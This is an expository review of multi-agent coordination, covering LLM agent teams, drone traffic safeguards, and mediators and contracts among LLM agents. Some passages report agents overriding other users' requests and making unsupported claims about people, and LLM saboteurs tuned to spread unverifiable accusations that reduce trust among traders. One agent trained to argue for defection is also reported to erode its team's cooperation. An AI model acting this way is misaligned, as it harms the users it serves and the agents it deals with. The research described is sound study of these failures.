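The last column shows how much extra work coordination failures caused, as Kim and colleagues estimated from the agents' logs. It does not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often as a single agent. The independent teams failed 63 per cent of tasks and the single agent 53.4 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2. For the teams with an orchestrator, the ratio was almost exactly 1. After controlling for other factors, Kim and colleagues also found no significant link between the log measure and success.

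The independent teams were at a disadvantage because the program that combined their answers joined them together without comparing them, whereas an orchestrator could catch a contradiction or a missing fact. Agents left out necessary context in 8.3 per cent of cases with an orchestrator and in 24.1 per cent when they worked independently. But debating agents also checked one another, and they completed slightly more tasks than the teams with an orchestrator, so the results are stronger evidence for checking than for putting one agent in charge.

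Whether an orchestrator helped depended on the task. In financial analysis, one agent could study company filings while another read the news, and the orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. Even the independent agents did much better than a single agent on this task, so much of the gain came from dividing the work. In the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on the last, the orchestrator cut the success rate from 56.8 to 28.2 per cent. It would assign one agent to look up a recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item, although a single agent could do all of this in three short steps.

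Kim and colleagues concluded that with a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four have too little reasoning left for the task itself. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, a November 2026 study of agents building web applications, found a somewhat higher limit. The amount of text processed per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose again in larger teams.

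### A thousand agents

In the same month, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described a far larger team. Anthropic had 1,000 agents write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One lead agent divided the problem and assigned the parts to the other 999, which asked the lead about anything unclear. They finished in 28.7 hours.

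The lead handled the overall division of work but did not have to settle every conflict. Agents claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work in a shared database that could handle a thousand agents writing at once. Each agent worked on its own copy of the files and submitted finished proofs to a common version, where an automatic grader checked them.

Earlier attempts had gone wrong because they lacked such a structure. In the project that led to Anthropic's first complete formal proof, the agents at first lost track of each other's work and stopped working together effectively. A platform that recorded which statements still needed proofs solved the problem. For the larger experiment, Anthropic initially put all the agents on one machine, which reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the 100-agent runs ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, and the team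 had to stop or restart them. Giving each agent its own virtual machine removed that bottleneck.

This extends the evidence beyond 2025, when the largest team Kim and colleagues tried had nine agents. It does not refute their result, because Anthropic did not hold the total budget fixed. A formal proof is also an unusually favourable task, since it splits into many separate statements and a computer can check each one. The agents also started with 47 lemmas that the earlier project had proved.

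The thousand agents all worked for one principal, but in the teams studied in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), each agent represented a different user. The users shared something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four simulated settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, and larger teams were more likely to stall.

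Appointing a leader and stating clear priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. For group food orders, a rule that blocked agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than retrying did. A leader can therefore fix some coordination failures, but others need a much simpler check. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) offers a possible reason why a leader can help. Agents work together well when they can treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but they struggle as equals with separate goals and no clear hierarchy.

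### Copies, regions and exceptions

A second copy is the usual protection against a single point of failure, but the UK failure shows that identical copies share their faults. A separately written backup is less likely to fail on the same input, though it costs more and may give different rulings.

Another option is to fall back on the agents. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues propose that a car arriving at an unfamiliar junction should first try to contact a manager, then use the cars' own protocol if it gets no answer. The same rule could keep a junction open after its manager fails, at least in light traffic. But it would be dangerous if only some cars lost contact. A car with a reservation would cross without broadcasting a claim, and a car without contact would treat the silence as a sign the junction was free. As at Überlingen, the agents would be following different authorities, so they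 would all need to switch together.

Dividing the territory among several arbiters reduces each one's workload and the damage if one fails. Dresner and Stone put a manager at each junction partly because a computer running a whole city would be "a very sensitive point of failure". A local manager can still cause problems for its neighbours, for example by clearing its own queue into a street that is already full. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) extends the reservation system to a network of junctions, coordinated by market mechanisms. Any such coordination adds something that the junctions share, and so another way for them to fail together.

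An arbiter can handle far more agents if they consult it only when they are in conflict. Suppose 100 agents each take ten actions a minute, and one action in a hundred causes a conflict. An arbiter that needs two seconds per decision would have 2,000 seconds of work every minute if it reviewed every action, but only 20 if it reviewed just the conflicts. This approach depends on something other than the arbiter detecting conflicts reliably, because an agent that does not notice a conflict will not ask for a ruling.

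None of these measures deals with an arbiter that is working normally but makes wrong decisions. If a junction manager has an inaccurate map, it can send many cars into danger, and a backup that uses the same map will repeat the error. The best protection is a check that uses different information, such as the cars' own sensors. Dresner and Stone's cars had to ignore their sensors to achieve such short delays, so a junction that kept this check active would have to space cars farther apart and would lose some of the manager's speed advantage.

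The arbiter also decides who waits. First come, first served seems neutral and needs little information, but Dresner and Stone's manager could switch to another policy without notifying the cars. This flexibility helps engineers but also makes favouritism hard for drivers to detect. One later design auctions reservations so that people in a hurry can pay to cross sooner, and *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) examines the questions this raises. Bids reflect wealth as well as urgency, so a rich person on a shopping trip might outbid a poor person who is late for work.

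Some limits on this power are easy to build in. Dresner and Stone restricted the manager to a few types of message, all sent over a channel that others can monitor, and it controls cars only while they cross. An auditor with records of those messages could check whether similar cars had waited for similar times. Letting agents choose whether to use an arbiter, as they can with mediators in game theory, would also discourage abuse, but drivers have little choice about who runs the junctions on their route.

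## Agent-side, central and mixed designs compared in one simulated airspace

Researchers tested free flight and the junction manager mainly against the systems those designs would replace. Metropolis II, the simulation of drone traffic over Vienna, compared agent-side, central and mixed designs with one another. The mixed design had the fewest intrusions. Later experiments also support mixing, but they suggest that much of the mixed design's advantage in Vienna came from something other than mixing.

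### Three designs over Vienna

Outside the city centre, the simulated drones could fly over the rooftops in almost any direction. In the centre they had to stay above the streets, between the buildings, so they could avoid one another only by changing speed or height. Three competing teams each built one design, according to CORDIS's *Metropolis 2*, the project's page in the European Union's database of research results.

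The central planner gave each flight a route and one of 16 height layers. It chose the layers to minimise conflicts, then delayed departures to remove the rest. Once in the air, the drones took no action when another drone came too close.

In the mixed design, a planner looked for a route along streets that no other drone would be using at the time, and kept the drone on the ground if it found none. Drones resolved the remaining conflicts in flight by changing speed or height, and the team kept some height layers free for this. The planner also penalised routes through the centre's streets, so many flights went around them.

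The decentralised design resolved no conflicts before take-off and relied on avoidance in flight, helped by one-way streets and altitude rules.

Veytia and colleagues ran the designs at five traffic levels, from 1,660 to 8,290 aircraft per run, with nine randomly generated sets of traffic at each level. They also varied the wind (0, 1, 3 or 5 knots) and the number of rogue aircraft in the air at once (0, 33, 66 or 100).

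| | Central | Mixed | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts per flight | Fewest | Slightly more than central | Most, by about ten times in heavy traffic |
| Intrusions | Similar to decentralised | Fewest | Similar to central, slightly more in the heaviest traffic |
| Average delay | Low | Highest, rising steeply with traffic | Low, rising slightly with traffic |
| How evenly flights shared the delay | Less evenly than mixed in light traffic | Least evenly in heavy traffic | Most evenly |
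| Extra intrusions with rogue aircraft | Similar to decentralised | Fewest | Similar to central, but more variable |

The central and decentralised designs had similar numbers of intrusions, but the decentralised design had many more conflicts. Suppose central planning leaves 100 conflicts, of which 20 become intrusions and the other 80 might be false alarms. If the decentralised design has 1,000 conflicts and also 20 intrusions, 98 per cent of its conflicts do not become intrusions. Counting only conflicts would make it look ten times as dangerous. However, its safety depends on the drones reacting successfully each time, in many more encounters.

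CORDIS reports that central planning had no safety advantage over in-flight separation, even without wind or rogue aircraft. This is surprising because drones that follow a perfect plan perfectly should have no intrusions. Veytia and colleagues conclude that a planner cannot anticipate everything, so some in-flight separation remains necessary.

### Rogue aircraft

The rogue aircraft flew in from outside the city, crossed the centre along the streets and changed height at random places. In all three designs, intrusions generally rose with the number of rogue aircraft. The central design, whose drones could not react at all, was affected about as much as the decentralised one. Veytia and colleagues had expected the rogue aircraft to cause most trouble for the in-flight part of each design, which has to deal with uncooperative aircraft.

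Veytia and colleagues attribute the mixed design's better result to how its planner spread traffic and to a more effective in-flight method. The rogue aircraft crossed the centre, and the mixed design had sent much of its own traffic elsewhere, so it may also have done better simply because fewer drones were there.

### The ring road

The same detour complicates the main result because, in heavy traffic, the mixed design's peak number of drones over the central streets was only about half that of either other design. Morfin Veytia (2026), in *Constrained Urban Airspace Design*, notes that a street network makes flight paths converge at its intersections, so moving traffic off the streets removes conflicts regardless of who is responsible for separation. The drones that went around the centre also flew in roughly the same direction at the same speed, which made conflicts less likely. When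 Veytia and colleagues compared the designs with equal numbers of aircraft over the streets, the mixed design still had the fewest intrusions, but by a smaller margin.

The mixed design's lead from its ring road is not evidence for mixing, because a central planner could have used a ring road too, and a published congestion charge could have pushed self-separating drones onto one. The ring road also caused part of the mixed design's delays by lengthening flights. Another part may come from the height layers that the team kept free for avoidance, which left the mixed design's planner with half the cruising space of the central one. A different mixed design might therefore be faster, and Veytia and colleagues propose one with less strict planning.

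Even the decentralised design relied on a central body to publish congestion costs for the streets. *Decentralised Traffic Management for Constrained Urban Airspace* (Morfin Veytia, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2024) tested the effect of such information in simulated traffic over Rotterdam. Every ten seconds, the system grouped the places where conflicts or intrusions had occurred in the previous ten minutes and doubled the cost of flying through the busier groups. Each drone then decided for itself whether to take another route. Safety events fell by 30 per cent, while the distance flown rose by 6 per cent. The city and the method differed from those in Metropolis II, so the figure does not carry over directly, but it suggests that the central body there may have prevented a substantial share of intrusions without giving drones any orders.

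The quality of each team's rules also mattered. In Metropolis II's decentralised design, a drone had to move into a special height layer to slow down for a turn, even if other drones were already there. Badea (2025), in *Conflict Detection and Resolution for Constrained Urban Airspace*, let drones slow down in their normal layer when the turning layer was occupied, which cut intrusions over the streets by up to about 40 per cent. Because one turning rule can make this much difference, comparing three separately built designs cannot show how much of the gap between them comes from placing safeguards in the agents, in a central system or in both.

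### The same streets for every design

Badea then ran a fairer comparison, again over central Vienna but with the same streets, drones and height layers throughout. There were four levels of planning:

- no planning, with heights assigned at random
- a planned height for each flight
- a planned height, route and departure time
- all of these, plus an exact arrival time at every point on the route

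Badea tested each level of planning with and without in-flight avoidance. Without wind or delays, avoidance reduced intrusions at every level, and the fewest occurred when it was combined with the most detailed plans. This is much stronger evidence for mixing than Metropolis II provides, because none of Badea's designs had a ring road.

Central planning and in-flight separation no longer tied, however; planning alone did better, which Badea attributes to an improved planner. The drones that relied on in-flight avoidance alone were also at a disadvantage because they flew at random heights, without the height rules and congestion information of Metropolis II's decentralised design. The experiment therefore shows that better planning helps, but it does not fairly test the best agent-side design.

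Assigning heights, the simplest form of planning, gave the largest relative improvement. It removed many of the intrusions and also shortened flights, because more drones could stay low. Adding a choice of route and departure time made little further difference unless the drones also had to keep to exact times. A city could therefore get much of the benefit from a shared service that only assigns heights.

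Intrusions rose sharply at every level of planning when one flight in ten left late, by an average of ten seconds. At the simulated cruising speed of 15 metres per second, a drone that is ten seconds late is 150 metres from where the planner expects it, nearly five times the required separation of 32 metres. In-flight avoidance restored only some of the lost safety.

Drones following plans with exact times coped better with wind because they could speed up or slow down to stay on schedule, though only within their limits. Holding a ground speed of 15 metres per second against a headwind of 4 requires an airspeed of 19, and the simulated drone could reach only 18.

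### A planner that does less

*Resilient conflict detection and resolution for high-uncertainty constrained urban airspace operations* (Badea, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2025) compared exact timetables with a planner that only prevents crowding. This planner limits how many drones may be due at a crossing, at a given height, within a set period, and leaves the drones to handle individual encounters.

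In the strictest version, only one drone may be due at a crossing in each 20-second window. A new window starts every ten seconds, to keep drones from bunching up where one window ends and the next begins. A drone due at 36 seconds falls into the windows from 20 to 40 and from 30 to 50, so the planner tries to send no other drone to that crossing between 20 and 50 seconds.

Badea and colleagues combined the planners with three methods of in-flight avoidance. In the most cautious method, a drone considers every street that a nearby drone might turn into. If the other drone is closer to a crossing where they could meet, the first drone stops before the crossing. It waits to brake until it has to, so many apparent conflicts disappear before then.

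In 660 simulations with more than 7 million flights, combining the strictest crowd limit with the most cautious drones led to the fewest intrusions in calm conditions. Wind made this combination only slightly less safe. Late departures made exact timetables much less safe, partly because late drones flew faster to catch up, but had little effect on how well the crowd limits worked. Flights under the crowd limits took about 20 seconds, or 5 per cent, longer than under the timetables because more drones took detours.

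Delay affected both safeguards. It put drones away from their planned positions, and it created crowds in which a drone had to avoid several others at once, which made in-flight avoidance less effective. Avoidance manoeuvres could then delay drones further. The crowd limits helped because they left room for such errors and gave the drones simpler conflicts to resolve.

The same research group ran most of these experiments, using simplified wind. The later ones included only one type of drone and no rogue aircraft. Badea, Morfin Veytia and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Very-low-level U-space Conflict Detection and Resolution* that the cautious method assumes every aircraft cooperates, and they would leave uncooperative aircraft to a separate onboard system similar to TCAS. The best combination of planner and drones, unlike the three Metropolis II designs, has therefore not been tested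 with rogue aircraft.

### When safeguards multiply

The usual argument for two safeguards is that an intrusion happens only if both fail. If each misses 1 conflict in 100, and their failures are independent, both miss only 1 conflict in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a common cause that disables both. The common cause strikes in 1 conflict in 1,000. Each safeguard also fails separately in 9 conflicts in 1,000. The chance that both fail is approximately:

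0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.001081

This is about 1 in 925, so the pair fails almost eleven times as often as it would if the failures were independent. More generally, if each safeguard fails with probability p and a share β of its failures has a common cause, the probability that both fail is about βp + ((1 − β)p)².

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
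| 1 per cent | 1 in 5,050 |
| 10 per cent | 1 in 925 |
| 50 per cent | 1 in 199 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

When a tenth of the failures have a common cause, that cause accounts for more than nine in ten cases where both safeguards fail together. Improving either safeguard without addressing the common cause then achieves very little, and adding a third may not help much either. Plans for urban air traffic often include three layers, which *Declarative Problem Solving in UAM Strategic Deconfliction* (2026) lists as planning before departure, in-flight separation using live data, and onboard collision avoidance. If the third layer also misses 1 conflict in 100 and is vulnerable to the same common cause, all three fail together about once in 999 conflicts, compared with once in 925 for two.

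Each safeguard's failure rate also has to be based on the conflicts it faces. In-flight avoidance might miss 1 in 100 conflicts in ordinary traffic but 1 in 10 of those the planner misses, because these involve crowds and late drones. If the planner misses 1 in 100 conflicts, both safeguards would then miss 1 in 1,000, even if no single fault disabled both. Planning can also make the remaining conflicts easier. If crowd limits meant that in-flight avoidance missed only 1 in 200 of them, both safeguards would miss 1 in 20,000, compared with the 1 in 10,000 expected from multiplying the planner's rate by the ordinary-traffic rate.

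The planner does not know a rogue aircraft's route and cannot plan around it, so there is no second failure rate to multiply by. If a drone misses 1 such conflict in 100, then 1 in 100 results in an intrusion. Sending other traffic elsewhere reduces the number of encounters, but once one begins, only in-flight avoidance can prevent an intrusion.

### Keeping failures apart

Two safeguards are less likely to fail together if they use different information. A planner and a drone's avoidance software usually both rely on satellite positioning. If the signal is wrong, the drone leaves its planned route without detecting the error and broadcasts a false position to its neighbours. A camera or radar on the drone would not share that fault. Badea and colleagues' simulations did not include sensor errors or delayed messages, so they may make the combination of planning and in-flight avoidance look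 safer than it would be in practice.

The safeguards also need different software, preferably written by people with different assumptions. Britain's backup flight-planning system did not help in 2023 because it ran the same program on the same flight plan. Each safeguard should also work when the other is down. A drone that needs a live connection to the planning service to locate its neighbours will lose both protections when the connection fails.

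Each safeguard should be able to trigger a response without the other's agreement. Badea combined two ways for drones to detect conflicts, one that projected their current motion in a straight line and one that used their intended routes. Drones that reacted to an alarm from either method had slightly fewer intrusions than drones that used straight-line projection alone. Drones that reacted only when both methods agreed had considerably more, and often recognised a conflict only seconds before the intrusion. If two independent detectors each miss 1 conflict in 100, a drone that acts on either alarm misses 1 in 10,000, while one that waits for both misses about 1 in 50.

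That rule applies only to alarms. Contradictory instructions need a fixed ranking instead, as Überlingen showed.

An operator can use its own records to check whether the planner and in-flight avoidance fail independently. Suppose the planner has missed 1,000 conflicts, and in-flight avoidance normally fails in 1 conflict in 100. If the failures are independent, in-flight avoidance should have failed in about 10 of the 1,000. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, it should have failed in about 108.

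## Agents with opposed interests: better rules or better motives

The simulated drones over Vienna gave way because their designers had programmed them to, and apart from the rogue aircraft, none of them stood to gain by refusing. Companies that write their own software may gain a lot by refusing. Suppose two delivery companies share a district and can each reserve only the airspace they need or pad their reservations in case of delays. If both reserve only what they need, each earns 2 points. If both pad, each earns 1 because they get in each other's way. If only one pads, it earns 3 and the other earns 0 because it has few usable routes left.

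This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a clash between private gain and shared benefit. Game theorists call the modest choice cooperating and the greedy one defecting. Defecting earns a company one point more whatever the other does (3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if it defects). So both defect and earn 1 each, though they would each earn 2 if both cooperated. Promises don't help, because a company that breaks its promise still earns the extra point.

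One solution is to change the rules so that agents gain by cooperating, which requires a shared layer. The other is for developers to build the safeguard into the agents themselves, by making them care about how many points the other side gets.

### A mediator nobody has to use

*Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) studies mediators, third parties that act for any agent that asks them to. A public mediator announces in advance what it will do in every case. It can't overrule anyone, so it has less power than an arbiter. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2021) describes delegation as an extra yes-or-no choice that each player makes alongside its ordinary action. If a player says no, its own action stands.

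Suppose a mediator announces that it will cooperate on behalf of both companies if both delegate to it. If only one delegates, it will defect on that company's behalf. Each company now has three options, with these payoffs:

| Company's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If the other company cooperates or defects on its own, the mediator defects for the company that delegated, which earns what it would have earned by defecting itself. If the other company also delegates, the mediator cooperates for both and each earns 2, whereas defecting would have earned 1. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and sometimes better. It also beats cooperating directly, whatever the other company does, because the mediator never leaves its client as the only one cooperating.

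The argument is fragile in two ways. A company gains nothing by delegating if it expects the other to defect, so both may go on defecting. The argument also depends on the mediator being free. With a fee of 0.1 points, a company would delegate only if it thought the other was more than 10% likely to delegate too.

The mediator's threat to defect is tolerable when agents are competing for airspace on a booking system, but not when two drones are about to collide. The worst outcome for both drones is that neither yields, and a mediator could deter refusals to yield only by sometimes refusing as well and letting the drones hit each other. A fixed order of priority, like the address rule in TCAS, suits that case better.

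### Four mechanisms compared

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use mediators and similar mechanisms as the theory predicts. They told six models from 2024 and 2025 to maximise their own points in four games: the prisoner's dilemma above, a three-player game about paying into a common fund, a price war between two sellers, and a game about trusting a partner with an investment. Every model played every other, and together they made more than 50,000 decisions.

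Without any mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, often cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues then added one mechanism at a time.

In the repeated game, the same players meet each round and remember what happened before. After each round there is an 80 per cent chance of another, so a game lasts five rounds on average. If a player's partner cooperates until the first betrayal and always defects after it, cooperating throughout earns 2 × 5 = 10 points on average. Defecting from the start earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each of the four expected later rounds, or 7 on average.

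With reputation, players change partners each round but can see a new partner's record. In a fuller version, they can also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.

With contracts, players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. If a defector must pay a cooperating partner 2 points, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from mutual cooperation, and cooperating against a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 from mutual defection.

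The models themselves proposed and voted on the terms for mediation and contracts. In the results, 0 is the score when everyone defects and 1 is the score when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
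| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The last column comes from a simulation of competition, in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps. Competition removed what little cooperation there was without a mechanism. It also removed models that used a mechanism badly, such as GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B, which often failed to delegate even when delegating was in their interest. These failures explain most of the gap between mediation and contracts before competition.

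Tewolde and colleagues also proved that each mechanism, except the simpler form of reputation, can make cooperation stable among rational players if repeated games are likely enough to continue. The large differences in the middle column therefore reflect how well the models used the mechanisms. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators are easier to understand than reputation systems, which require an agent to interpret other agents' histories. He also warns that the ranking applies to the versions tested. For instance, the reputation systems gave the models no shared standard for judging a record.

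Selection was limited to the six models, none of which was built to exploit the mechanisms. The result shows that cooperation can survive competition from ordinary selfish players, but not that it can survive a determined attacker.

### A market with saboteurs

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) did include attackers. Eighteen selfish agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and had to barter for the other two. An agent could accept an offer, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Over 200 rounds, Ng and Shen added 16 saboteurs that always cheated.

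Honest traders earned an average of 1,556 points each with a mediator, 1,209 with only messages and a memory of past partners, and 1,130 with contracts. Contracts had ranked first in *CoopEval*, where the software made the agreed payments automatically. In this experiment, an agent could sign a contract and then break it for a penalty of 6 points, and agents broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due. The steps needed to make a contract also discouraged trade. Agents made 2,717 trades with contracts, 8,330 with the mediator, which took a single step to use, and 12,563 with neither.

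Ng and Shen then gave the saboteurs a language model and rewrote their instructions six times to find a stronger attack. The best version cited a real trade and added an accusation nobody could check, such as a claim that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. In the 50 rounds after the first saboteurs arrived, honest agents traded with each other 28.5 per cent less than when the saboteurs were simpler. Over the whole run, their earnings fell by 13.3 per cent, but the market kept working.

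Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so small differences mean little. Their first attack raised honest traders' earnings by 14 per cent. They attribute this to the extra trade, but it could also be chance.

### What a contract leaves out

A contract can set terms only for circumstances that it describes and that somebody can verify. Suppose a pond can safely yield 20 fish in a good month and 10 in a poor one, but a contract between two fishing companies can't set a separate cap for each kind of month. Economists call such a contract incomplete. With a cap of 10, the companies give up 10 fish in every good month, and with a cap of 20, they deplete the pond in the poor ones.

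Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, used this idea to argue that better rules cannot do the whole job. Let ω be the state of the world, such as a good or a poor month, and let M be a set of rules. W*(ω) is the highest total payoff possible in that state. W(M, ω) is the highest total that self-interested agents can reach in equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing only its own action. The expected loss from relying on the rules is:

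Δ(M) = E[W*(ω) − W(M, ω)]

The theorem is that Δ(M) is greater than zero for every available set of rules. It assumes that under any such rules, there is some chance of a state in which the best outcome is not an equilibrium. The proof from this assumption takes a few lines, because selfish agents in that state must reach a worse outcome.

The main question is therefore when the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues prove that it holds in two situations where defecting always pays. In the first, an agent can defect without leaving evidence. The rules must then treat it the same as a cooperator, so no fine or reward can remove its gain. In the second, defecting leaves evidence, but the gain exceeds the largest possible fine. With full evidence and unlimited fines, the loss can disappear. The conference abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* accordingly limits the claim to "common" mechanisms.

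Prosocial agents, which give weight to others' welfare, can recover the loss. In Huang and colleagues' model, such an agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times the group's total. If λ is high enough, the best outcome becomes an equilibrium even where no contract can enforce it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting gains an agent 1 point and reduces its partner's score by 2, so an agent cooperates if it values its partner's points at more than half its own (λ above 1). This result also holds only if the agents know enough to identify the best outcome. If the fishing companies can't tell a good month from a poor one either, they won't know how much to catch, even with good motives.

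The theorem guarantees a loss but not a large one. To test it, Huang and colleagues designed a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a contract can verify whether an agent cooperates but not how hard it works. Applied to the payoffs 2, 1, 3 and 0, and multiplied by 12 to remove fractions, their formula gives these payoffs to an agent when both agents cooperate:

| | Partner works hard | Partner slacks |
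|---|---|---|
| Agent works hard | 22 | 19 |
| Agent slacks | 24 | 18 |

The total is highest, at 44, when both agents work hard, but this outcome is unstable because each can then gain 2 points by slacking. The outcome in which one slacks while the other works is stable and gives a total of 43. In this example, a contract that only rules out defection can therefore achieve about 98 per cent of the possible welfare, provided that the agents settle on who slacks.

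### Motives against contracts

In the experiments, selfish agents did much worse than that. Huang and colleagues told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's, and gave the rest neither instruction. The agents played with no contract, an unenforced agreement, or a contract enforced by a program. The table shows how often they reached the best outcome in the hidden-effort game, averaged over five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

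| | Told to be selfish | Neither instruction | Told to be prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Unenforced agreement | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100.0% |
| Enforced contract | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |

Even with the enforced contract, selfish agents reached the single best outcome 60 percentage points less often than prosocial ones. When Huang and colleagues removed the hidden effort, so that the contract could cover everything, the gap fell to 16 points, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the theory well. But counting only the best outcome exaggerates the harm. Selfish agents with an enforced contract earned 63 per cent of the points that prosocial agents earned without one. In a second game, the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates, they earned 87 per cent.

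The result in the right-hand column is also less impressive than it looks, because Huang and colleagues told those agents to maximise the group's total and then scored them on whether they did. The experiment shows that the models can follow this instruction when every player has received it, but it can't show that a prosocial motive would last among players with other instructions.

The middle column may be more relevant to ordinary agents. Models with neither instruction rarely reached the best outcome without an agreement. With one, they reached it almost nine times in ten, whether or not anyone enforced the agreement. They had to keep their word but didn't have to be altruists, although prompts had also guided them through the negotiation.

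In a longer game, agents fished a shared pond for several months. Going from no prosocial agents to five raised the total catch by about 120 units on average and made the fish last about four months longer. Unenforced agreements added about 30 units. Enforced contracts didn't raise the catch, largely because the agents set the limits too low and seldom revised them. A good contract was possible in this game, at least when the fish multiplied at a fixed rate, but the agents failed to write one.

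### Who guarantees the rules

In all these experiments, the mediators and enforced contracts were part of the simulation's software, so they couldn't cheat, go bankrupt or favour a client. Ng and Shen's saboteurs attacked the trust between traders but couldn't corrupt the mediator. A real mediator needs control over its clients' actions, reliable information about who has delegated, and some guarantee that it will follow its published plan. An escrow service nearly meets these requirements by holding both sides' goods or money until each has delivered, but no equivalent service can hold an agent's effort or good faith.

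Payments also need an authority to enforce them. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz consider payments practical on commercial platforms that already charge per use, but note that open-source and decentralised systems often have no such authority.

An agent may refuse to delegate to an honest mediator if it would do better on its own. Suppose the highest possible total is 6, but reaching it gives all 6 points to one agent and none to its partner. The partner can earn 1 by defecting, so it will not delegate to a mediator that always aims for the highest total. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) found that in a game of this type, agents trained with such a mediator learned to defect, just as they did without one. A mediator that had to keep both agents willing to delegate did much better,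 though it could not reach the highest total.

### Whether good motives last

A prosocial agent doesn't need anyone to enforce its good behaviour, but others can take advantage of it. An agent that cares about its partner's points more than half as much as its own will cooperate even with a partner that always defects, and earn 0 every time. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single defector can ruin the shared resource and gain relative to everyone else.

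Competition can then remove the generous agents. When Tewolde and colleagues let the better-earning models spread without any mechanism, GPT-4o ended with a score of −0.335, below what it would have earned if everyone had defected. Huang and colleagues independently estimated each model's λ from its choices and found that only GPT-4o had a clearly prosocial value, at least 4.1, while the other four were close to zero. But GPT-4o may be erratic rather than generous. Its choices were the least consistent of the five, and in *CoopEval* it sometimes recognised the more profitable action but chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

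Principals may not want prosocial agents. If each delivery company can choose between a selfish and a prosocial agent, the choice has the same payoffs as the original game. Two prosocial agents earn 2 each, two selfish agents earn 1 each, and when the types are mixed, the selfish agent earns 3 and the prosocial one earns 0. Each company will therefore choose the selfish agent, which moves the dilemma from the agents to their principals without solving it.

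Madmon and Tennenholtz analyse this choice between agents as a game. In one example, two companies select bargaining agents, and each does best with a cheap model whatever the other selects. The second company also gains by adding a tool that looks up market prices. They end up with payoffs of 3.90 each, although better models and no tool would have given them 3.91 and 4.23. If a platform bans the tool, the total payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second company's falls to 3.85, so it has a reason to oppose the ban. Madmon and Tennenholtz conclude that a mediator should influence which agents companies deploy. Prosocial agents would then depend on a shared layer to keep them in use.

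Agents could also check each other's motives before dealing with each other. Huang and colleagues suggest that an agent might inspect another's source code for its prosocial setting. That would protect prosocial agents from exploitation, but only if somebody can prove that the other agent is running the code that was inspected.

### One cooperative agent among others

If cooperation spreads from agent to agent, developers may not need to change every agent. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You Only Align Once* with a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five agents. Each team's members discuss every move and then vote on it. They trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-14B, on another model's arguments for cooperating and put it on a team with four copies without this training.

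The single trained agent raised the share of rounds in which its team cooperated from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent. It did so mainly by arguing; when it could only announce its vote, the share was only 38 per cent. Some of the effect lasted after Hsing and colleagues removed the trained agent from teams that had reached stable cooperation, though the rate fell from 92.6 to 64.3 per cent.

This is good evidence that an agent can persuade its own teammates, who share its payoff, but weak evidence that it can persuade a rival. Hsing and colleagues also selected training examples in which the agent kept cooperating whatever the opponent did, and discarded any that argued for retaliation. The resulting agent may be persuasive, but it is also easy to exploit.

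Agents in a simulated barter economy had more reason to distrust one another, since either side could break a deal. They met in pairs, so a trained agent couldn't address a whole group. Training 20 or 40 per cent of the population to be altruists didn't make the untrained agents' deals with one another more successful. Their success rate rose slightly, from 34.8 to 38.2 per cent, only when half the population were trained altruists, though it reached 55.3 per cent late in that simulation.

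Bad behaviour can spread in the same way. In a team of models that cooperated 62 per cent of the time, one agent trained to argue for defecting cut the rate to 13 per cent. On an open network, where anyone can add an agent, persuasion may therefore help an attacker as much as a well-meaning developer.

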